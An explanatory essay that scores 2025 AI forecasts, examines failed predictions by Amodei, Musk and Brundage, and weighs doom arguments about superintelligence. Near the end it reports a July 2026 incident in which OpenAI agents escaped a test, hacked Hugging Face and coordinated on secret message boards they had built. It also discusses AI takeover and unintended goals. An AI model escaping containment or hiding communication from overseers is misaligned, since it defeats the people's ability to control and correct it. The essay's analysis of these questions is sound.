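The two closest forecasts were partly lucky. On FrontierMath, people who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median about 30 points too low, and OpenAI's reported score of 24% beat that median before the year began. Those who answered afterwards overreacted and gave a median about 10 points too high. About a third of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and the rest after, and their combined median was 40%. With a different mix, the median could have been much less accurate.

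OpenAI measured the o3 score itself, but the year-end result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The RE-Bench result is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better, so the RE-Bench forecast may also have been too low.

### Risk, revenue and public concern

The other questions were about AI's effects outside benchmarks. Four used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models could be without safeguards, from low to critical.

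| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Will its level for model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Will its level for persuasion rise from medium to high? | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |
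| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents underestimated the biological and chemical risk. A model could reach OpenAI's "high" risk level either by helping to create new threats or by giving useful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and they didn't expect it to give that kind of help either. The results depend on OpenAI's ratings of its own models, so they are weaker evidence of the danger than an outside test would be.

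This question also has a disputable answer. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because the new categories were different. The question later counted as a yes. Whether to include it makes a large difference to how accurate the forecasts look. A common score for probabilities is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25. The median forecasts on the three resolved questions get 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Without the disputed question, they get 0.14.

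The revenue miss was bigger, and it is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that these forecasters were carried away by hype. Part of the miss came from another outdated baseline. The organisers had given the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the true total was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the newer figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains perhaps $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, faster than the median forecast implied.

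Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is much lower when a company is growing fast. Cotra confused the two when she scored her own answers. This didn't affect her forecast of $17 billion, because she had reached it by multiplying the organisers' annualised baseline. Unlike the group, she was too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she still finished third.

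The respondents overestimated public concern, as AI 2027 did. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to more than quadruple from under 0.5%, but it rose by about half. A few forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would get people's attention. A critic could fairly take this as a sign that people who think a lot about AI overestimate how much others think about it.

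Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. The share that did was between 70% and 87% for each benchmark, but only 58% for revenue. These figures are limited evidence of how well respondents judged their uncertainty, because all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, and only about a third to two-fifths of those who answered a question gave a valid range.

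### Shorter and longer timelines

Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. If AI progress in 2025 had been disappointing, the forecasts of those who expected HLMI by 2030 should have been noticeably less accurate than the others'.

Forecasters with early dates did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those with later dates, with an average score of −0.014 against +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI calculated a p-value of 0.39, so if the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The test gives no reason to think that early dates went with bad forecasts for 2025, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

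It gives no reason to trust the early dates either. The AI Futures Project wrote that since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030, one might "naively" conclude that the world was on track for 2030. That conclusion is naive because the respondents with later dates were at least as accurate, so the same reasoning would put the world on track for their dates too.

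Benchmarks can't settle this because people with very different timelines may expect the same scores. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean for real work. RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback and can be done one at a time, while a working AI researcher deals with many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. An AI could beat the expert's score on RE-Bench and still be far from automating research. The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in real work was wide in early 2025, when AI tools slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial. Revenue is some evidence that AI is useful in real work, since customers pay for what a model does for them, but they may also be paying in the hope of later benefits.

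### How much weight the survey can bear

The respondents chose to take part, and many probably followed the researchers who had publicised the survey. They worried about AI and enjoyed making numerical forecasts, so they may have been more careful than the movement's most outspoken members. The survey had no matching group of sceptics, so the results can't show whether Marcus or Krishnan would have done better on the same questions.

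The survey's organisers were not neutral either. Two of the three, Lifland and Dean, had also written AI 2027. Lifland decided how to resolve the questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest also collaborated on Epoch AI's analysis of the results. Most of the outcomes are public numbers that critics can look up, which limited the room for bias. The organisers had more discretion over the question on biological and chemical risk, and in deciding how much of xAI's revenue came from AI after the company bought the social network X.

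They did publish results that were awkward for their own side. RE-Bench was Larsen and Kokotajlo's worst benchmark relative to the other forecasters, because they expected faster progress than occurred. Of the five benchmarks, it is the closest to the automated AI research that their scenario depends on.

### Early signs for 2026

The organisers ran a new edition in January 2026, with forecasts for the end of 2026 and added questions on how much AI speeds up work. The closest thing to an interim result so far is Cotra's running check of the separate predictions she published in January.

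She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. She then raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

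In August Cotra checked ten more predictions, five that she had thought about 80% likely to come true in 2026 and five about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had already solved every problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate is one forecaster's judgement, made with help from AI models, and she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

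The 2025 survey lacked a comparison with other groups, but one will be possible for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about six hours by late December, so all three groups expected slower progress than that.

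## Short-dated predictions that failed, and who made them

Some of the best-known people in a field can be badly wrong even when the median survey answer is reasonable. Three prominent people who warn about AI made public predictions with deadlines in 2025, and these gave critics stronger grounds for criticism than anything in AI 2027.

| Who | Prediction | Date | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
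| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | 10 March 2025 | June to September 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 13 March 2024 | End of 2025 | False |
| Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | "Really dangerous AI capabilities" would arrive that year | 2025 | End of 2025 | No known disaster; the capability is disputed |

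### Amodei on code

When asked about jobs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "may" be writing practically all of it within a year. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other code and whether its design was secure. Three days later, a photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" and presented his remark as a flat prediction that AI would be writing all code within a year.

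Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about employment in general, which suggests he meant all code, and on that reading his prediction was far off. More than six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of all code would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for Amodei to have been right.

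Greenblatt tested the more generous reading of Amodei's prediction, that it applied only to Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the prediction, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would understand the prediction that way.

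Amodei did not concede that his prediction had failed. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Greenblatt was more concerned about this response than about the original mistake.

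Amodei's mistake was moderate. Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 35% chance that the prediction would not come true within six months. He estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability.

Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months to reach 90%, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's official figure was lower. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share could have been 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so,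 because Amodei, its chief executive, had famously predicted that figure. Anthropic put the share before February 2025 in the low single digits, so Amodei was right that it would rise steeply but too optimistic about how soon it would reach 90%.

AI can also write a large share of the code without making programmers much faster. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and with AI she adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that she would never have bothered to make. AI now writes 90% of her code, but her main work goes no faster. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code. One reader expected them to be at least four times as productive, arguing that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge. The little evidence available at the time favoured Greenblatt. In autumn 2025, when Claude was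 probably already writing most of the code they merged, Anthropic's employees estimated that it made them 20–40% faster.

### Musk on an AI smarter than any human

Musk posted his prediction on X on 13 March 2024, according to Modern Ghana's *‘AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029’ — Elon Musk*. In an interview the next month, he set a slightly later deadline. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as guessing "around the end of next year", while HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years". The latest deadline consistent with these quotes is April 2026.

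The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* graded the original post "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. An AI can beat every human at some tasks and lose to most of them at others. But an AI "smarter than any single human" ought to have no obvious gaps, and in August 2026 Cotra still thought AI was far from being able to organise a wedding. Musk made a bolder claim in 2025, when he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and if not, then "next year for sure". It had not arrived by late November 2026.

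Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that AGI hadn't materialised, contrary to predictions from "Elon Musk and others". He was right about Musk, who had predicted AGI by a date that had passed.

### Brundage on dangerous capabilities

Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, said in 2025 that "really dangerous AI capabilities that could cause a very serious incident" seemed to be coming that year, "from what I can tell". By a very serious incident, he meant one that caused billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths.

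The review graded this "likely false" and found no strong sign that it had come true. But Brundage was predicting a capability that *could* cause an incident on that scale, and the grade would be fair if he had predicted the incident itself, since nobody has identified one in 2025. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may go years without anyone using it that way, because the people with access don't want to, or because the company has trained it to refuse.

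There is some evidence for the capability. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "high" level of biological risk. By the end of the year OpenAI had raised its rating. It worried that models would help people with little scientific training reproduce threats experts already knew about. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models might reach a similar level in 2025. Hacking ability came later. Axios (2025) reported that in December OpenAI was still warning that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" risk.

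A company's own "high" rating doesn't show that a model could have caused hundreds of deaths, so Brundage's prediction is unproven. A critic who says he predicted a disaster for 2025 has misread him, though his wording also made the prediction hard to disprove.

### Whether such failures were typical

Jessica Taylor, who compiles the yearly review, is a former research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute. She found that predictions for 2025 were mostly too high, based on twelve forecasts, nine of which expected more than happened. One of the exceptions was her own 2023 prediction that AI would probably still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy.

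Most of the nine failed predictions were not warnings. One X user expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Aidan McLau estimated a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another user expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, but the best model scored 37.2%.

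Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that it favours bold forecasters. Suppose a hundred people privately guess a benchmark score, and their guesses are spread evenly around the right answer. If only the ten with the highest guesses post them, a reviewer will find ten overestimates, even though the guesses were right on average. The AI Digest survey is less prone to this problem because every participant got the same questions.

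Her result is still useful to anyone who reads about AI online, because striking predictions are the ones that circulate. Nine of the twelve missed, which is a good reason to doubt the next striking prediction. The result is much weaker evidence about people who publish a range of dates with probabilities.

### Predictions that were not due in 2025

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told The Atlantic in August 2025 that the world was two years away from something it could lose control over, which sets his deadline at August 2027. Like Brundage, he was describing what a system could do, so the lack of a catastrophe by then would not by itself prove him wrong.

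Amodei's warning about jobs has a longer deadline. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August Sacks wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". If he had Amodei's warning in mind, he dismissed it less than three months into a period that runs until May 2030.

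Sacks argued that models still needed people to give them context and check their output. That is good evidence that mass replacement hadn't begun, but Amodei had allowed for such a stage. He had said in March that AI would make programmers more productive as long as they were needed for the parts it did badly, and that AI would eventually take over those parts too. Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether and how soon that will happen. Lichtenberg countered Sacks with a survey in which layoffs jumped 140% in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is too little evidence to settle this, and "technological updates" can include much besides AI.

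### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In a blog post about its March 2025 submission on AI policy to the White House's science office, Anthropic said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful AI" it means a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can independently carry out tasks that take days or weeks. Amodei also expects companies to be able to run millions of copies of such a system at 10 to 100 times human speed.

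Greenblatt examined this forecast for Redwood Research in autumn 2025 and found that Anthropic's confidence varied from one text to another. The submission said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post attributed the date to an essay by Amodei, but the essay said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In the same month as the submission, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70 or 80% confident of Nobel-level AI in two, three or "maybe four" years, which extends to March 2029. A critic can fairly quote the blog post, but it is the boldest version of the forecast.

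To make the test clear, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He also inferred that powerful AI would be able to do AI research with virtually no human help. If no AI is plainly close to that by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

His main reason was that the trend in time horizons pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what automating a company's engineering would take. He also argued that automated engineering wouldn't immediately produce powerful AI, since he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

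To test Anthropic's prediction before July 2027, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. He did this by compressing AI 2027's scenario so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Those that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Those that take two weeks |
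| September 2026 | About 5 times | Those that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Virtually all research engineering |

By July 2026 the best models could often complete METR's 12-to-24-hour tasks. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figures for real engineering inside an AI company, which gives 6 to 12 hours, or about a working day. On this rough comparison, AI reached the table's March 2026 level about four months late, but about five months earlier than Greenblatt, who had expected that level at the end of 2026, had forecast.

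The speed-up is harder to match to a row. In August, Kokotajlo guessed that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, which is slightly above the row for March. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up on average, which falls between the rows for June and September. METR's study found speed-ups far below any of these.

The first part of Anthropic's window is nearly over, and powerful AI has not arrived. Evidence from the second half of 2026 has made the company's date look less outlandish than it did when Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, though that deadline is six months later than Greenblatt's. Anthropic's forecast is not yet due, but it is still unlikely to come true.

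### Who counts as a safety advocate

Musk and Amodei run companies that sell AI, so it is debatable whether their failed predictions count as safety advocates' predictions. But both men publicly argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which fits the usual meaning of "safety advocate." Critics who call Anthropic a company of "doomers" also have some basis for the connection. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei says he left OpenAI because its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments will have to act to some extent. Lichtenberg put him at one end of the debate over AI and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the other.

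Advocates also cite the executives when it helps their case. They point to the executives' signatures on the 2023 statement as a sign that the danger is real, and AI 2027's preface mentioned the executives' dates before giving its own. If the executives are credible when they warn of danger, their mistaken predictions should count too.

But an executive who says AI will soon be extremely powerful is also describing his product. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to claim that its predictions were basically right. Mowshowitz, however, couldn't see what Anthropic gained from the claim about code, and concluded that Amodei had probably believed it and misjudged how quickly companies adopt new tools.

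Other advocates' views of these predictions seem more important than Amodei's motives. When he made the claim about code, Mowshowitz wrote that he would bet against it, and later criticised himself for not being more sceptical. Greenblatt had also expected it to fail. He takes the risk from AI seriously, putting the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals take over the world within ten years at about 20%, but he gave only a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by Anthropic's date. He knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected it so early.

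It is fair to hold these predictions against Amodei, Musk and Anthropic by name, and to be more sceptical of the next dates they give, but not to hold them against people who had publicly disputed them beforehand. Brundage's prediction does belong to the safety advocates, as does Tegmark's. Brundage had left OpenAI and was criticising it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that he objected to the company's account of how it had released an early model, GPT-2.

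### How OpenAI's promotion of GPT-5 became its critics' problem

OpenAI did much to raise expectations for GPT-5. Altman had suggested in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, and at the launch he compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate. He never said that GPT-5 would be AGI, although Marcus, in his New York Times essay, took him to be implying something close to it.

When users were disappointed, Marcus drew the obvious conclusion that OpenAI had oversold its product. Krishnan instead used their disappointment to argue against the whole idea of imminent AGI.

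GPT-5's disappointing performance counts against safety advocates only if they had believed OpenAI's marketing, and most of those who wrote down their expectations had not. Greenblatt had guessed a time horizon of under three hours, and AI 2027 had described a summer of unreliable agents. If Krishnan meant safety advocates, he was blaming them for expectations that OpenAI had raised. An official who hears both the company's marketing and the advocates' warnings may remember them as one prediction, because both say AI will soon be enormously powerful.

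## Warnings without a date: what a disappointing model can and cannot refute

Some of the best-known warnings about AI give no year. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Neither set a deadline, so GPT-5 could not show that one had been missed. But a warning with no deadline is hard to test, and some of the people who gave these warnings sounded as though they had a date in mind.

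### What the two warnings claim

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the 2023 statement. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* quotes the statement's main clause: "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Someone who put the chance at 1% this century could sign it, just as people can want to prevent nuclear war without thinking it likely.

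The statement gives no date for a catastrophe, but The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, complains that the catastrophe "keeps failing to arrive on schedule". Among the alarmists it cites is the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the statement.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a former OpenAI employee, divides the argument into three claims:

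1. Today's training methods would give a superintelligence goals that its makers did not intend.
2. It could best achieve those goals without thriving humans, who use resources it needs and might build a rival.
3. It would be capable enough to kill everyone, whatever reasonable precautions people had taken.

The authors don't think the problem is insoluble. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once people know how to direct its goals. They doubt the usual trial and error will work, because engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas then have to work the first time on an AI that could kill everyone.

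Adler also notes that *If Anyone Builds It* does not argue that superintelligence will come soon, or that the technology behind ChatGPT will lead to it. The book considers these "hard calls", as opposed to "easy calls" about where a process will end up. For example, nobody can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move, but the ice cube will melt in a cup of water. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* compares this position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. The page says that superintelligence might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow.

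Some readers attributed a date to the book anyway. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both AI 2027 and the book as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. This describes the book's near-certainty fairly, provided that someone builds superintelligence, but the ten-year timeframe is not in the book.

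### What slower progress changes

Evidence that superintelligence is further off is almost no help in predicting what would happen if someone built it. Suppose an advocate gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035, and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if it does. She puts the chance of that catastrophe by 2035 at 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If a run of disappointing models persuades her to halve the 50%, the 20% falls to 10%. She should worry less about the next decade, but she has no reason yet to change the 40%.

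The two numbers are not completely independent. A delay gives researchers longer to learn how to direct an AI's goals, which could lower the 40%. And if today's methods can't produce superintelligence, as Marcus believes, it might come from a design that people understand better, in which case the book's condition would not hold. A critic could make a good argument from this, but would have to show that the new design is safer, and GPT-5 is not evidence of that.

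Many safety advocates reacted to 2025 roughly as they should have by this logic. For an MIT Technology Review article that December, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI. He published the article's introduction in his newsletter, Obsolete, as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of the interviewees said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish told him. But Lovely found that they still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous.

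Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Hinton talked more about politics than about how fast AI was progressing. He thought the biggest change in recent years was that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now call AI dangerous. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people in AI had long expected AGI to be many decades away, and that most now expected it in somewhere between a few years and 20 years. She thought even a possibility of AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem.

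How urgently governments should act depends on the pace of AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to restrict superintelligence research. Suppose such a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, and superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. If governments start now, the chance that it arrives before the treaty is ready is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If they wait five years, it is about 49%. With a 1% chance each year, the figures are about 8% and 12%. Waiting still increases the risk, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 15, and a government with other problems might reasonably decide to wait. A slowdown would therefore have been a fair argument against emergency measures, but progress did not slow.

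Marcus is closer to Toner on this than his attacks on "doomers" suggest. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. But he also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and writes that even if we have 10 to 20 years, "it's not a lot".

### The dates that readers heard

An audience may infer a date even when an advocate declines to give one. Aaronson is hardly a hostile critic, and the authors had shown him a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet in a blog post named after the book, he summed up Yudkowsky's decades of warnings as saying that AI "might soon exceed human abilities". The book encourages this reading by calling ten years "not a lot of time to prepare" and urging humanity not to kill itself by trying to build superintelligence "next year".

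Soares went further in an interview with The Atlantic, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American retirement account. He also told Wong, "We've run out of time". In the full passage, he meant time to put adequate technical safeguards in place, because the industry was moving too fast. Quoted by itself, the remark sounds like a forecast of imminent disaster.

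That is a comparison of two speeds. If the safeguards need twenty years of work and superintelligence is ten years away, there is too little time even though superintelligence isn't imminent. Skipping a pension is also consistent with a wide range of dates for superintelligence, since retirement can be decades away. But Soares's remark, unlike the book's main claim, depends on how fast AI is improving, so a real slowdown would have counted against it.

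The most detailed argument about implied dates took place online that December. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy and others in its circle had held badly mistaken timelines. One reader doubted that Cotra's 2020 estimate of about 2050 had aged worse than Yudkowsky's own views. The reader admitted that Yudkowsky had never published an official forecast, but pointed to two things he had done:

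- In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030.
- In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he tweeted that people conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten.

A child conceived that month would start kindergarten in about September 2028. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". He had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were false. If she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, he said, her timelines were too long.

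The reader was not satisfied and argued, in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that Yudkowsky had attacked late dates much harder than early ones, and that his writing implied a median of 2028 to 2030 for an AI capable of destroying humanity. The reader thought there was a nearly even chance that such an AI would arrive after 2037, in which case Yudkowsky's implied forecast would have done worse than Cotra's explicit one.

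The bet is much better evidence than the tweet. People normally take an even-odds bet only if they think they have at least a 50% chance of winning, though they also bet to make a point. The tweet began by playing down the excitement about ChatGPT, and included a guess that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". A "fair chance" could mean 50% or 80%.

Yudkowsky's more considered statements were far less precise. MIRI, his institute, quotes a 2009 conversation in which he expected a self-improving AI in "one to ten decades", or between 2019 and 2109.

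Another commenter objected to rewarding people who make only joking predictions while others write 100-page reports. A reply pointed out that if Yudkowsky really made no forecast, believing so doesn't reward him. The reply is right, but his habit of joking makes it harder to tell whether he made one. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for his institute, "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem.

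His defence is that one can know a danger is growing without being able to predict when it will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his critique of Cotra's report, he imagines a law by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum. This is a good reason not to name a year, but it hardly justifies criticising only the people who name late ones.

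A critic can therefore fairly say that Yudkowsky has hinted at a date around 2028 to 2030, but not that the book predicted one. GPT-5 came out years before even the hinted date.

### Whether anything could count against the warning

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object instead that the case for doom can't be tested. All three worked at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They expected a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence that everyone would die, and found that it wasn't. If no observation could count against a theory, the fact that it hasn't been refuted is not evidence for it.

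The distinction between easy and hard calls doesn't fully answer the critics. Some think it is a cop-out, because the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future. The ice cube is an exception, but we trust that prediction because we have seen many ice cubes melt, and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

The book's claim would be proved false if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. That test is useless as a guide to policy, because if the claim is true, nobody will be alive to learn from it. Adding a probability and a deadline helps less than one might expect. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in autumn 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and that Hinton called this "not unreasonable". If Hubinger's figure was 10% and humanity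 survives to 2036, that outcome will have been only about 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of no risk as under his.

The steps of the argument are easier to attack than its conclusion. Adler mentions Timothy B. Lee, a journalist sceptical of catastrophic risk. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a company at some point and do significant damage, but he doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that being very intelligent makes so much difference. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes Pinker, a psychologist, who likewise argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that AI will keep becoming more intelligent and will "at some point" exceed humans. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how much power greater intelligence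 would bring. If Lee or Pinker is right, the third of Adler's claims is doubtful, whenever superintelligence arrives.

The claim about unintended goals is also testable now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how about 1,200 agents coordinated on secret message boards they had built. Cotra, who helped investigate, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The incident is real evidence that a leading company could not reliably control its agents, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

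Anyone who counts such incidents in favour of the warning has to count their absence against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's training gives AIs dangerous unintended goals. She puts the chance of an escape like this within a year at 60% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. An escape should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%, and a year without one should lower it to 36%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a weak AI's good behaviour is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, but that would also weaken the evidence from a weak AI's bad behaviour.

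Advocates have been much clearer about what would change their forecast dates than about what would make them less worried about the danger. Greenblatt set July 2027 as the test of Anthropic's forecast, and the AI Futures Project revises its medians in public. The book's web page on timing gives no result that would make its authors less worried. In Adler's account, the nearest thing to such a result is a technical advance that would let people give AIs goals far more precisely than anyone can today. He doesn't say how the authors would recognise this advance before the attempt that has to succeed.

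Adler is less certain than they are, but he thinks even a 1–2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone would be an outlandish risk to accept. With a threshold that low, only very strong reassuring evidence would change the policy. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate would need evidence eleven times as likely if the warning is false as if it is true, just to get down to 1%.
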